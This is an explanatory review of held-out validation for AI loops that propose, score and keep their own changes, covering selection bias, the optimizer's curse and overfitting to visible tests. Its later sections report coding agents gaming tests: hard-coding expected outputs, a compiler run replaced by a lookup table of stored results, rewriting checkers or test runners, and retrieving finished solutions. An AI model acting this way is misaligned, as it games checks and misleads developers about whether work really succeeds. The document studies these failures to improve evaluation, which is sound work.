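# Held-out validation as a check on systems that grade their own proposals

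## The loop that proposes, grades and keeps its own changes

Held-out validation means testing a change on cases its maker has not seen. Statisticians have used it since the 1930s to measure how well a fitted formula predicts new data. It is now also used in artificial intelligence, where many systems improve in a loop. The system proposes a change to a prompt, a program or a model, scores the changed version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Because it keeps changes based on the score alone, without anyone having to read them or understand why they work, errors in the score carry over into the system.

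Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran loops of this kind on question-answering and programming tasks, keeping every change that raised the score. On average, 45.59% of the changes they kept were not real improvements.

In each round of the loop, a *proposer* suggests a change. The proposer is usually a language model instructed to find and repair failures. The changed version is the *candidate*, and the current version is the *incumbent*. An *evaluator* scores both. It can be a test suite, a dataset with known answers, a simulator, or a language model acting as judge. An *acceptance rule*, which many papers call a gate, uses the scores to decide which version starts the next round. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an account of 123 rounds of a loop that taught skills to robots, describes the process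 in evolutionary terms, with the proposer supplying variation and everything else supplying selection. It argues that selection determined what the loop learned far more than the proposer did.

Let S(H) be the average score that version H would earn over all the cases it could meet, and let Ŝ(H) be its average over the cases actually run. The simplest acceptance rule replaces the incumbent H with the candidate H′ whenever Ŝ(H′) > Ŝ(H). Its users want S(H′) > S(H), which they cannot observe. Gao and colleagues call this simple rule greedy. It is also common practice. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a statistical replacement, describes current agents as deciding on "unguarded point estimates", meaning averages with no allowance for error.

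Much of the recent work changes a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The harness affects practical matters, such as whether the model reads the right file before editing it or recovers after a failed command. Often the same model works inside the harness and proposes edits to it. Such a loop is *self-grading* only if the system that makes a proposal also produces or controls the score that decides whether the proposal is kept. A loop scored by a fixed test suite outside the model's control is therefore not self-grading.

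### One round, in an invented example

An online kitchen appliance shop uses a language model as a support agent. The agent's two-page prompt covers refunds, tone and when to hand a request over to a person. The shop's engineers collect 300 past customer requests, and an experienced employee writes down the right outcome for each: refund, replacement, repair or handover to a person. The evaluator runs the agent on a request and marks a pass if the agent reaches that outcome. The engineers randomly split the requests into three sets of 100.

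With its current prompt, the agent passes 60 requests in the first pile, and the 40 failures go into a log. The proposer receives the prompt, the 40 failed transcripts and the outcome the employee wanted in each. In eleven of them, a customer's item arrived broken, the refund window had closed, and the agent refused a refund. The proposer adds a rule that damage on arrival overrides the window. It also finds three customers with a loose lid on the same model of kettle, and adds an instruction to send a new lid whenever a customer mentions that model.

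The evaluator runs the edited prompt on the first pile, and 78 requests pass. A greedy rule that uses only this pile's score keeps the edit and records a gain of 18 points. On the second pile, which the proposer has never read, 61 requests pass with the old prompt and 65 with the new one. The damage rule helps there too, because some of those customers also received broken goods. The kettle line helps nobody, and it causes one customer who asked about the kettle's cord to get a lid. The gain on this pile is 4 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

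The first pile holds the *visible cases*, whose content the proposer can see. The other two hold the *held-out* or *hidden cases*, whose content it never sees. The *gap* is the score on visible cases minus the score on held-out cases. For the old prompt it is 60 − 61 = −1, about what one expects between two random piles. For the new prompt it is 78 − 65 = 13. *Overfitting* is improvement on the cases used for choosing that does not carry over to new ones. It accounts for most of the 18 points the new prompt gained on the visible cases.

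### Hidden cases that still steer the search

Suppose the engineers now also require a new prompt to do no worse than the incumbent on the second pile. This kind of rule is called a *non-regression gate*. In the next round, a candidate passes 82 requests in the first pile and 59 in the second, and the gate rejects it. The second pile is now a *gate set*, a set of hidden cases used to decide whether a candidate survives. The third pile is the *final test set*. The engineers use it only to report the result after the loop has stopped, so it influences no decision.

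After thirty rounds, the proposer has not read any request from the second pile, but the loop has chosen the current prompt through thirty comparisons on that pile's 100 customers. Among edits that made no real difference, the loop kept those that happened to suit these customers and discarded the rest. The score on the second pile will therefore tend to be somewhat too high, even if none of its text leaked, and measuring the excess requires the third pile.

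Withholding the scores from the proposer does not fully solve this. In the loop that Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, the proposer receives only the gate's verdict, which is whether it promoted a candidate and which one. That verdict still reveals something about the hidden cases. If the gate rejects three short prompts, the proposer may start writing long ones, and the next candidate then depends on the same cases that will score it. *Adaptive reuse* means scoring many candidates on the same cases when later candidates depend on earlier scores, and it can happen even if the proposer receives only a yes or no.

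The literature uses "held-out" for both gate sets and final test sets, so it is worth checking which kind a reported held-out gain comes from. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of a gate set. Its system runs a model on a visible split of tasks, groups the failures by cause, and asks the same model for several small, distinct edits to its harness. The evaluator scores every edit on the visible split and on a hidden one, and the system accepts an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises. One accepted edit added a message, shown to the agent after 50 tool messages, saying that it seemed to be stuck in a loop and should take the smallest remaining step.

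MiniMax M2.5's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the visible split and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the hidden split. All nine pairings of model and task set improved on both splits. This is evidence that the edits did more than patch the failures the proposer had read. But the hidden split was also used to decide which edits to keep. Rejecting every edit that lowers the hidden score makes a lower final hidden score unlikely even if the edits are no real improvement, and some of the 21-point gain may come from selecting edits that scored well by luck. Testing on a third split that played no part in the selection would have separated real improvement from luck.

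In *RRSI*, by contrast, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to inform the proposer and pick the winner, and the hidden tasks influenced neither step. In one of their experiments, the loop worked on 120 legal tasks, and they held back 40 more legal tasks and three other benchmarks (standard public sets of test tasks) until the end. In an experiment on classifying forest cover, Sun and colleagues used separate examples for each role: 50,000 for training, 20,000 for feedback to the proposer, 2,000 or 10,000 for a gate that ran for 200 rounds, and another 50,000 to measure how much the accepted changes actually helped.

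| Loop | Visible cases | Gate set | Final test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent (invented) | first pile | second pile | third pile |
| Zhang and colleagues | "held-in" split | "held-out" split | none |
| Xia and colleagues | "evolve set", which also picks the winner | none | held-out tasks and other benchmarks |
| Sun and colleagues | training and development sets | "evaluation set" | "held-out set" |

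An acceptance rule can include cost as well as accuracy. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent used notes from 16 earlier runs to write itself four new pieces of advice. With the advice, it scored 0.944 on visible tasks against the incumbent's 0.927, and both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on hidden tasks. The gate rejected the advice because it made the agent 2.02 times as expensive to run, above the limit of 1.5. Because the incumbent already had a perfect score on the gate's hidden tasks, they could reveal a loss but not a gain.

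### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used held-out data to measure how well a finished formula predicts decades before they used it to choose between formulas. Selmer Larson warned psychologists in 1931 that the fit of a regression equation to its own data is likely to be "deceptively large". *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) recounts that by 1951 Charles Mosier was insisting on a separate sample and Edward Cureton was writing that least squares "over-fits". Researchers began using held-out data to choose between formulas only in the 1970s, according to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009).

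Machine learning researchers adopted the split between training and test data in the late 1980s, but soon blurred the distinction between the two. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, quote a recollection that researchers in the speech-recognition programme behind one of the first such datasets had objected to two tests a year, but then began testing themselves every hour. Statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, according to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

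Competitions restored the separation. For its film-recommendation prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. Scores on half of them appeared on a public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the other half determined the winner. The self-improvement loops of 2026 involve the same choice about which data to reserve for the final judgment, but a program takes the place of the teams.

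### Where such loops run in 2026

Prompt and harness optimisation is the busiest area. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes more than a dozen systems that diagnose failures, propose edits, validate them and deploy the ones that pass. LangChain's *Better Harness* advises customers to think of evaluation cases as "training data" for the harness.

Coding agents use tests to check their work, and some now rewrite their own code and keep the versions that solve more programming tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls this pattern evaluate-and-select and notes that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, which gives developers a reason to keep N small. Tests also encourage *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve its purpose. Shah and Kathrotia describe searches that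 can produce programs containing a lookup table of expected answers, which pass every visible check but fail on hidden inputs.

Machine-learning research agents apply the loop to training code. In the basic version that *Rehearse* (2026) starts from, the agent edits the code, trains a model from start to finish, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. Anthropic has used such agents to study an AI safety problem: how a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. It scores their methods on a held-out test set.

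In all of these settings, the visible score tends to overstate the real gain, for three reasons. First, scores from a finite number of cases are partly luck, so a rule that keeps the highest scorer favours lucky changes. Second, the proposer writes its changes in response to the cases it has read, so some of them help only on those cases. Third, a model that judges its own change is likely to miss the mistakes it made, because it brings the same errors to the judging.

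## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

Luck alone is enough to make the winning score too high, even if nobody cheats and the proposer never sees a single case.

Suppose the engineers at the shop with the support agent write 20 versions of its prompt that differ only in wording, and every version would handle 70% of all possible requests correctly. The engineers don't know this, so they test each version on its own random batch of 40 requests. A version passes 28 on average, but some batches happen to contain easier requests, and the versions that get them pass 31 or 33. The engineers pick the version with the most passes, which on average is about 33.4 out of 40, or 83.5%. On next month's requests, that version will pass about 70%, like all the others.

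### How large the excess is

A measured score is the true quality plus noise: Ŝ = S + ε. If each case is a pass or a fail, and a candidate passes a fraction p of all the cases it could meet, then its score on n random cases varies around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which statisticians call the standard error. With p = 0.7 and n = 40 it is √(0.21/40) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points. For a candidate picked before the test, the noise is about as likely to help as to hurt, and it averages out to zero. For a candidate picked because of its high score, it does not, because high scorers tend to be lucky.

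The winner's average excess is the expected maximum of k noise terms. If the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the chance that one draw lands more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), so about k·e^(−t²/2) of the k draws land that high. This number equals one when t = √(2 ln k), so the winner's excess is roughly σ√(2 ln k) when k is large. The formula is too high for small k. With 20 candidates, it gives 2.45 standard errors, while the exact value is 1.87. The shop's standard error is 7.2 points, so its winner looks 13.5 points too good on average.

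The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates and cases, assuming equally good candidates with a true accuracy of 70%, normal noise and independent scores.

| Candidates | 40 cases each | 400 cases each | 4,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 points | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 13.5 points | 4.3 points | 1.35 points |
| 100 | 18.2 points | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |

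The excess depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises it by about a third, while going from 400 cases to 40 more than triples it. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, derive the effect of extra cases by counting passes instead of percentages. With normal noise, the winner's surplus of lucky passes grows with the square root of the number of cases. Quadrupling the cases therefore doubles the surplus, but the excess in percentage points halves because the surplus is divided by four times as many cases.

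Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let agents built on Anthropic's Claude search for better models using validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, and found little overfitting in ordinary use. They attribute this to successful strategies being simple enough to fit into a very short prompt. The size of the validation sets may also be part of the reason. With 5,000 examples and an accuracy of 70%, the best of 50 equally good models would score only about 1.5 percentage points above its true accuracy.

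The shop's thirty rounds of comparisons on one gate set build up the same kind of excess gradually.

### Shared cases and real differences

Most loops run every candidate on the same cases, which makes the excess smaller. If the shop's engineers had tested all 20 versions on one batch of 40 requests, an easy batch would have raised all 20 scores together. Only luck specific to individual versions could then have affected which one won.

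If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the shared part of the noise has variance ρσ² and each candidate's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The expected excess is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 it halves, from 13.5 points to 6.8 in the shop's case. Slightly different versions of one prompt tend to pass and fail on the same requests, so their scores can be highly correlated. The correlation is rarely perfect, because a language model's answers usually vary from run to run, and even the same prompt can get different scores on the same 40 requests.

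Real differences in quality also reduce the excess. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of luck, so its noise is close to that of a candidate picked in advance. De la Pena and colleagues prove that the excess is never larger than it is among equally good candidates with the same noise.

The excess shrinks slowly as the candidates' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their earlier paper, simulated a choice among three alternatives whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. When the three are equal, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. When the distance is one standard error, the best alternative wins 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is still 0.54 standard errors too high, not 0.22 as the earlier paper reported because of a simulation mistake. The excess falls to 0.07 only when the distance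 reaches three standard errors. For prompts tested on 40 requests, that would mean true accuracies more than 20 points apart, and few edits make that much difference.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect one of its names. It deals with decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options, such as investment projects, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the decision maker should expect disappointment, because the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

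The curse does not necessarily mean the choice was wrong. The shop had no better prompt to choose. The mistake is to believe the 83.5%, for example by promising it to a manager or using it as the score next month's prompt has to beat.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy treats the options as draws from a common population and pulls each estimate towards the population's average, by more when the estimates are noisier. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a 2007 paper that presented much the same method but went almost unread.

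In the simplest version, let μ be the average true quality of the candidates, τ the standard deviation of their true qualities, and σ the standard error of a score. The corrected estimate for a candidate that scored Ŝ is

μ + (Ŝ − μ) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose the engineers know from experience that rewording a prompt moves its true accuracy by about 3 points (τ) around an average of 70%. With σ = 7.2, the fraction is 9/(9 + 52), or about 0.15, so a version that scored 83.5% has a corrected estimate of 72%. If all candidates ran on the same number of cases, the correction makes the winner's score more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some ran on fewer cases, it can also change the winner. The correction's main weakness is that the engineers have to guess or estimate τ, and they cannot estimate it well from few candidates.

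### When selection picks a worse candidate

Besides making the winner look better than it is, noise can make a search pick a candidate that is worse than one it already had. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied this second effect in the tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as how strongly to penalise complicated models.

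Their argument starts from the two parts of an estimate's error. Let G be the true performance of a model with given settings, and g the estimate of it from a finite sample. Then

E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + Var(g).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Cawley and Talbot argue that when an estimate is used to choose between settings, low variance is at least as important as the lack of bias that researchers often praise. If the estimate is 5 points too optimistic for every setting, the best setting still ranks first, but noise that differs from setting to setting can put another one first.

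They demonstrated the effect on artificial data, where they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a standard classifier on each one, step by step, to reduce its error in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the samples.

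Their test on 13 standard datasets is more worrying for anyone building a flexible search. They compared two versions of the same classifier. The simple version uses one scale for all features when measuring the similarity of two examples, and the flexible version uses a separate scale for each feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so a perfect search over the flexible version could never do worse. But the flexible version did significantly worse on most of the datasets and significantly better on only one. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version, even though it scored better on the criterion used for tuning. Having more settings to adjust gave the search more ways to find a score that was good by chance.

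Cawley and Talbot also measured how selection distorts published results. Some researchers tuned their settings once on all the data before splitting it to estimate the error. This made the classifier look better on all 13 datasets, by 1.2 percentage points on one about breast cancer, although it had only two settings to tune. Many of the distortions were about as large as the differences between methods that such studies set out to measure.

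### How often tuning loses what it gained

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how common this loss is in ordinary machine learning. A search has *overtuned* if its current choice has a higher true error than an earlier choice that it gave up for a better validation score. They estimated the true error on separate test data. They distinguish overtuning from an overstated validation score, which can be far too optimistic even if the search has not overtuned, as with the shop's 20 equal prompts.

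To compare tasks, they divide the loss by the largest improvement over the starting settings that any of the search's successive choices had reached. A value of 0 means the search lost none of that improvement, 0.1 means it lost a tenth, and 1 means it lost all of it. Above 1, the final choice is worse than the starting settings.

A reanalysis of the records of seven published studies, covering many learning algorithms and datasets, found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In 70%, the loss was below a tenth of the gain, and in about 10% the search ended up worse than where it began. These percentages cover only runs in which tuning had at some point improved test performance by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They exclude the other runs, about 38.5% of the total, because dividing by a gain close to zero gives meaningless numbers.

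The seven studies tried settings at random or from a fixed grid. Unlike Cawley and Talbot's tuning, they did not use the measured errors to decide which settings to try next, so all of the overestimation came from choosing the best score at the end.

One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%. To find out why the results differed so much, Schneider and colleagues looked at 14,400 random searches from one of these two studies, each of which tried 500 settings. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of overtuning were roughly half as high. Averaging over repeated rounds of cross-validation, instead of using a single validation split, cut the odds by almost 40%. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off. These findings fit the calculation for equal candidates, in which reducing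 noise helps a great deal and each extra candidate does a little more harm.

### Research agents on Kaggle competitions

Unlike a tuning search, which varies a few numbers, a research agent can rewrite the whole program. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past competitions on the website Kaggle to train the most accurate model. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor. It wrote a program, estimated the program's quality by cross-validation on the training data, revised it, and submitted the version with the best validation score. The researchers then scored the submissions on test data the agent had never used and counted how often they would have won a medal.

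One widely used agent's validation scores implied a medal rate that kept rising through the 24 hours, but the rate it actually achieved levelled off and even fell slightly.

They then asked how much of the shortfall came from the final choice. They took the programs an agent had written in a normal run and submitted the one with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. They call this an oracle because no real agent could do it. It raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. For comparison, the paper's improvements to the agents raised the best medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%, about 8 points.

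The comparison isolates the loss from selection because both choices come from the same collection of programs. The agent had already written a program that would have scored higher on the test, but it submitted a different one because of the validation scores. When the researchers also let the test score guide the search, two of the four agents did not improve further. For the other two, which always worked on their current best program, the final choice still accounted for more than 60% of the gap.

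However, the oracle benefits from the same kind of luck as the agents, because it picks the highest of many noisy test scores. Suppose the engineers test each of the shop's 20 equally good prompts on 40 new requests. The prompt that won the first test now averages 70%, while an oracle that picks the best new score averages 83.5%. The 13.5-point gap comes entirely from luck, though it could be mistaken for the result of poor selection, since no method of choosing among equally good prompts could have gained anything.

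Kaggle test sets usually contain far more than 40 cases, so their scores are less noisy, but a tiny difference in score can decide whether a submission passes the threshold for a medal. The 9 to 13 points are therefore better read as an upper limit on what a better final choice could recover. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group at Meta, attributes the apparent overfitting to noisy evaluation, not to memorised data.

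Toledo and colleagues also let each agent submit its three best programs by validation score and counted only the one that did best on the test. This recovered about 10 points. Here too, part of the gain comes from picking the best of three noisy test scores. But the programs with the best validation scores did better than programs chosen at random and put through the same procedure, which get the same help from luck. Validation scores were therefore useful for making a shortlist, but too noisy to pick the best program from it. A fairer oracle would choose the program on one half of the test data and score it on the other.

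## How proposals become fitted to the visible cases

A proposer that reads the visible cases can inflate its score even without luck. The appliance shop's instruction about kettle lids would have had a misleadingly high score on the visible requests even if it had been the only edit tried, with no others to choose from. Rerunning those requests a thousand times would not have exposed the problem, which shows only on requests the proposer has not read.

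### From stored answers to benchmark habits

The crudest way to fit a program to the visible tests is to store their answers in it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models programming problems with up to three visible tests each. In one problem, the program had to perform a calculation on a list of numbers, and the expected outputs in the visible tests were 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9. A model wrote a program that returns 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else.

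Other programs calculate their answers but also branch on details of the test inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) reproduces one that calculates an answer, then compares it with a list of known test outputs to decide how many decimals to print. For any number not on the list, it uses a default format. The calculation may be correct, but the list-based formatting works only for the tests.

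A program can also fit its tests without containing hard-coded answers. In *SpecBench*, a set of 30 programming tasks, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a database that supports SQL, the standard query language. The visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. Agents often wrote separate code for each command, and each piece passed its own test. But a realistic query that joined employees to departments, grouped them by a column from the departments table and filtered the groups failed, because the grouping code could not find columns that the join had brought in. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

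The hardest kind of fitting to recognise is advice that sounds general but relies on patterns specific to one benchmark. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve other agents' harnesses on five benchmarks. On one of them, PinchBench, two DeepSeek models wrote harnesses that used keywords to identify a task's category and then followed a prepared playbook for that category. The playbooks covered the categories the models had seen. One harness gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones, and the other gained 8.1 and lost 15.2.

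Across all 25 runs in that experiment, the selected version gained an average of 13.1 points on visible tasks and 1.8 on hidden ones, although both sets came from the same pool. Luck probably accounts for some of the difference, because the benchmarks had only 22 visible tasks each on average and the loop submitted whichever version scored best on them. But Wang and colleagues also examined the harnesses and found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. Hidden tasks from the same pool cannot reveal all such overfitting, since some edits help throughout one benchmark and fail on others.

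### Why detailed feedback favours narrow repairs

A failed test can return only "fail", or it can return the input, the program's output and the expected output. The fuller report helps a proposer find the cause of a bug, but it also gives the proposer enough information to write a fix that works only for that input.

If a test expects a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a proposer that learns only whether it passed would have to try about 500 stored answers on average to find the right one. A proposer that sees the expected value can store it at once. A fuller report also makes a general repair easier, but the proposer still has to work out why the calculation is wrong and fix it without breaking anything else. Detailed feedback therefore saves much more work on the narrow repair than on the general one.

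A greedy acceptance rule increases this advantage. A special branch for one failing case leaves the other cases alone, so the visible score rises. A general repair may break several passing tests before it is finished. An agent replacing its separate SQL commands with a shared design may have to go through a lower-scoring version, which a greedy rule would reject.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that visible tests can also anchor a model on particular values and draw its attention away from the written specification. Once every visible test passes, the feedback no longer identifies anything for the proposer to fix, even if the program still violates a requirement that only hidden tests check.

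Weaker models seem to depend on feedback the most. In *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026), a model with 35 billion parameters completed 4 of 15 tasks when it got no feedback from the hidden tests. It completed 8 when it learned whether those tests passed, and 10 when it saw the full results. GPT-5.4 completed 13 to 15 in every arrangement. Because the feedback came from the hidden tests, the weaker model may have improved by writing better programs, by fitting its programs more closely to the tests, or both.

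Withholding all examples also works poorly. Wang and colleagues had an agent build a program that translates scientific PDFs, three times in each of several conditions. All three programs built without an example case scored zero on the hidden cases. Programs built with two examples averaged 34.3 out of 100, and those built with four did no better. The agent needed a couple of examples of what a working result looked like.

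### What SpecBench measured

SpecBench tests how far a perfect score on visible tests can be trusted. Its tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task comes with a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests of single features and 93 hidden tests. Most of the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification requires. For every task, Zhao and colleagues have a reference program that passes both suites, so a perfect score is possible. They call the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates the reward hacking gap.

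The researchers work at Weco AI, which builds agents of this kind and developed AIDE, one of the three search methods they tested. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and usually continues from the one with the best visible score. The other two methods refine a single program step by step; one submits the last version and the other submits the best-scoring one. The results do not consistently favour AIDE, which produced the highest hidden scores with OpenAI's agent Codex but the largest gap with the open-source agent OpenCode.

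Most combinations of agent and search method came close to passing every visible test, so the visible scores could hardly distinguish good programs from bad ones. The hidden scores varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores with all three search methods. More capable models in the experiment had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The agents used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and current models may do better.

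The gap also grew with the size of the task, measured by the length of the reference program. The paper's abstract reports growth of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives about 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap rose from 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

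In these experiments, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the worst gaps often grew. One run by Codex, on the task of writing a compiler for the programming language C, shows how this can happen. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. At one point, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting program recognises a test program and produces the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

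Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combine features. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents could not build the combined features even when the visible tests covered them.

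### Inability and gaming

That last result is a reason not to call the whole gap reward hacking. A program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones whether its author exploited the tests or tried to solve the problem and made mistakes.

Honest mistakes can produce a large gap without any gaming. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of situations, independently of the others. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time. A test that needs four features to work passes 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, and one that needs eight passes about 66% of the time. The gap would be 14 points with four features and 29 with eight. If larger programs have to combine more features, their gaps will also be larger.

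Khalifa and colleagues say that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. One of their models wrote a program that added up time intervals but handled overlapping ones incorrectly, and it passed the visible tests because they contained no overlaps. They count this as an ordinary bug because nothing in the code refers to the tests. To distinguish such bugs from stored answers, they had another language model read the code, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones.

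Much of SpecBench's own evidence also suggests inability. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if they struggled to build large systems. When the researchers sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that did not work together or missed edge cases were much more common. They write that the SQL failure was not deliberate, but they include it in the reward hacking gap.

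Zhao and colleagues stretch the term "reward hacking" further in their test of Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The developers had never tested for this, because the more than 900 standard test programs they used were all valid. This is better described as incomplete testing than as reward hacking under human guidance, which is how Zhao and colleagues present it. The gap may also understate the compiler's weakness, because half of the hidden tests came from the same standard suite that it had already passed.

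EvilGenie, which first appeared in November 2025, offers a more direct way to separate the two explanations. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and hid up to 30% of each problem's tests. The agents could read the visible tests, and the test script printed the expected output after a failure. In 14 cases, an agent's solution passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The researchers then read the solutions.

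Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, for example because the evaluator accepted only one of several valid answers. The two groups of problems gave very different results:

| What the 14 solutions contained | 145 well-specified problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, too slow or missing an edge case | 4 | 0 |
| Heuristic that works only for some inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 5 |

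On well-specified problems, just two of the nine solutions that passed only the visible tests were clear reward hacking. The numbers are small, but they show why counting such solutions is a poor way to measure cheating. The agents cheated mostly on ambiguous problems, where an honest solution might not pass. Codex hard-coded test answers in four of the nine ambiguous problems and in only one of the 145 others. Agents can therefore game tests because they are unable to solve the problem, and a faulty test can lead even a capable agent to do so.

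Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a heuristic that passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem, because the tests did not include any inputs that would make it fail.

Fitting the tests does not require any intention to deceive. GenProg, a program from before the era of language models, repaired software by making random edits and keeping the versions that passed more tests. Gabor and colleagues recount that it once handled a sorting task by returning an empty list. The test checked only whether the output was in order, which an empty list always is, so GenProg's selection rule favored that version even though the program had no concept of a test.

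By 2015, researchers in automated program repair were treating this as a central problem of their field. That year, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard published *An analysis of patch plausibility and correctness*. In the title, "plausibility" means passing the given tests, and "correctness" means fixing the bug. Also in 2015, Edward Smith and colleagues used the word "overfitting" for patches that pass only the given tests. *ExecCritic* (2026), a paper on coding agents that learn to write tests, cites Qi's paper alongside newer work on detecting overfitting patches.

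Whether a gap comes from inability or gaming matters little when deciding whether to keep a change, because the change fails to deliver its apparent gain either way, but the remedies differ. More visible tests of combined features can help a capable agent that was working towards the wrong target, as they did with the SQL database. They help little if the agent cannot build the system, and an agent that stores answers can store the new ones too.

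### How often models cheat

Fitting code to the visible tests is only one form of cheating. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), lists seven suspicious behaviours that it found while training a model to repair software:

- writing code that is specialised to the visible tests
- changing the tests or their expected outputs
- changing the program that runs the tests
- choosing a patch by reasoning about how the grader works
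- searching the project's history for the fix
- looking up information about the fix online
- retrieving the finished solution itself

An automated review found code specialised to the visible tests in 30% of the model's attempts. Those attempts passed the final tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The model may have resorted to fitting the tests when it could not find a general repair, but the comparison cannot show which came first. Some of the 30% may be harmless, because programmers often read tests to learn what a program is supposed to do. The model retrieved the finished solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, so training that rewards passing is more likely to reinforce retrieval than fitting to the tests.

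Models can carry a habit of cheating from one task to another. Khalifa and colleagues trained small models on about 15,600 worked examples of an arithmetic puzzle. About 1.2% of the examples showed cheating, such as rewriting the program that checked the answer. The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them whenever that check passed, and tested them on ordinary programming problems. Among one Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers or cheated in similar ways rose from 3% before training to 38% after. The model had learned to rewrite the checker in the puzzle, but on the new problems it fitted its code to the tests instead.

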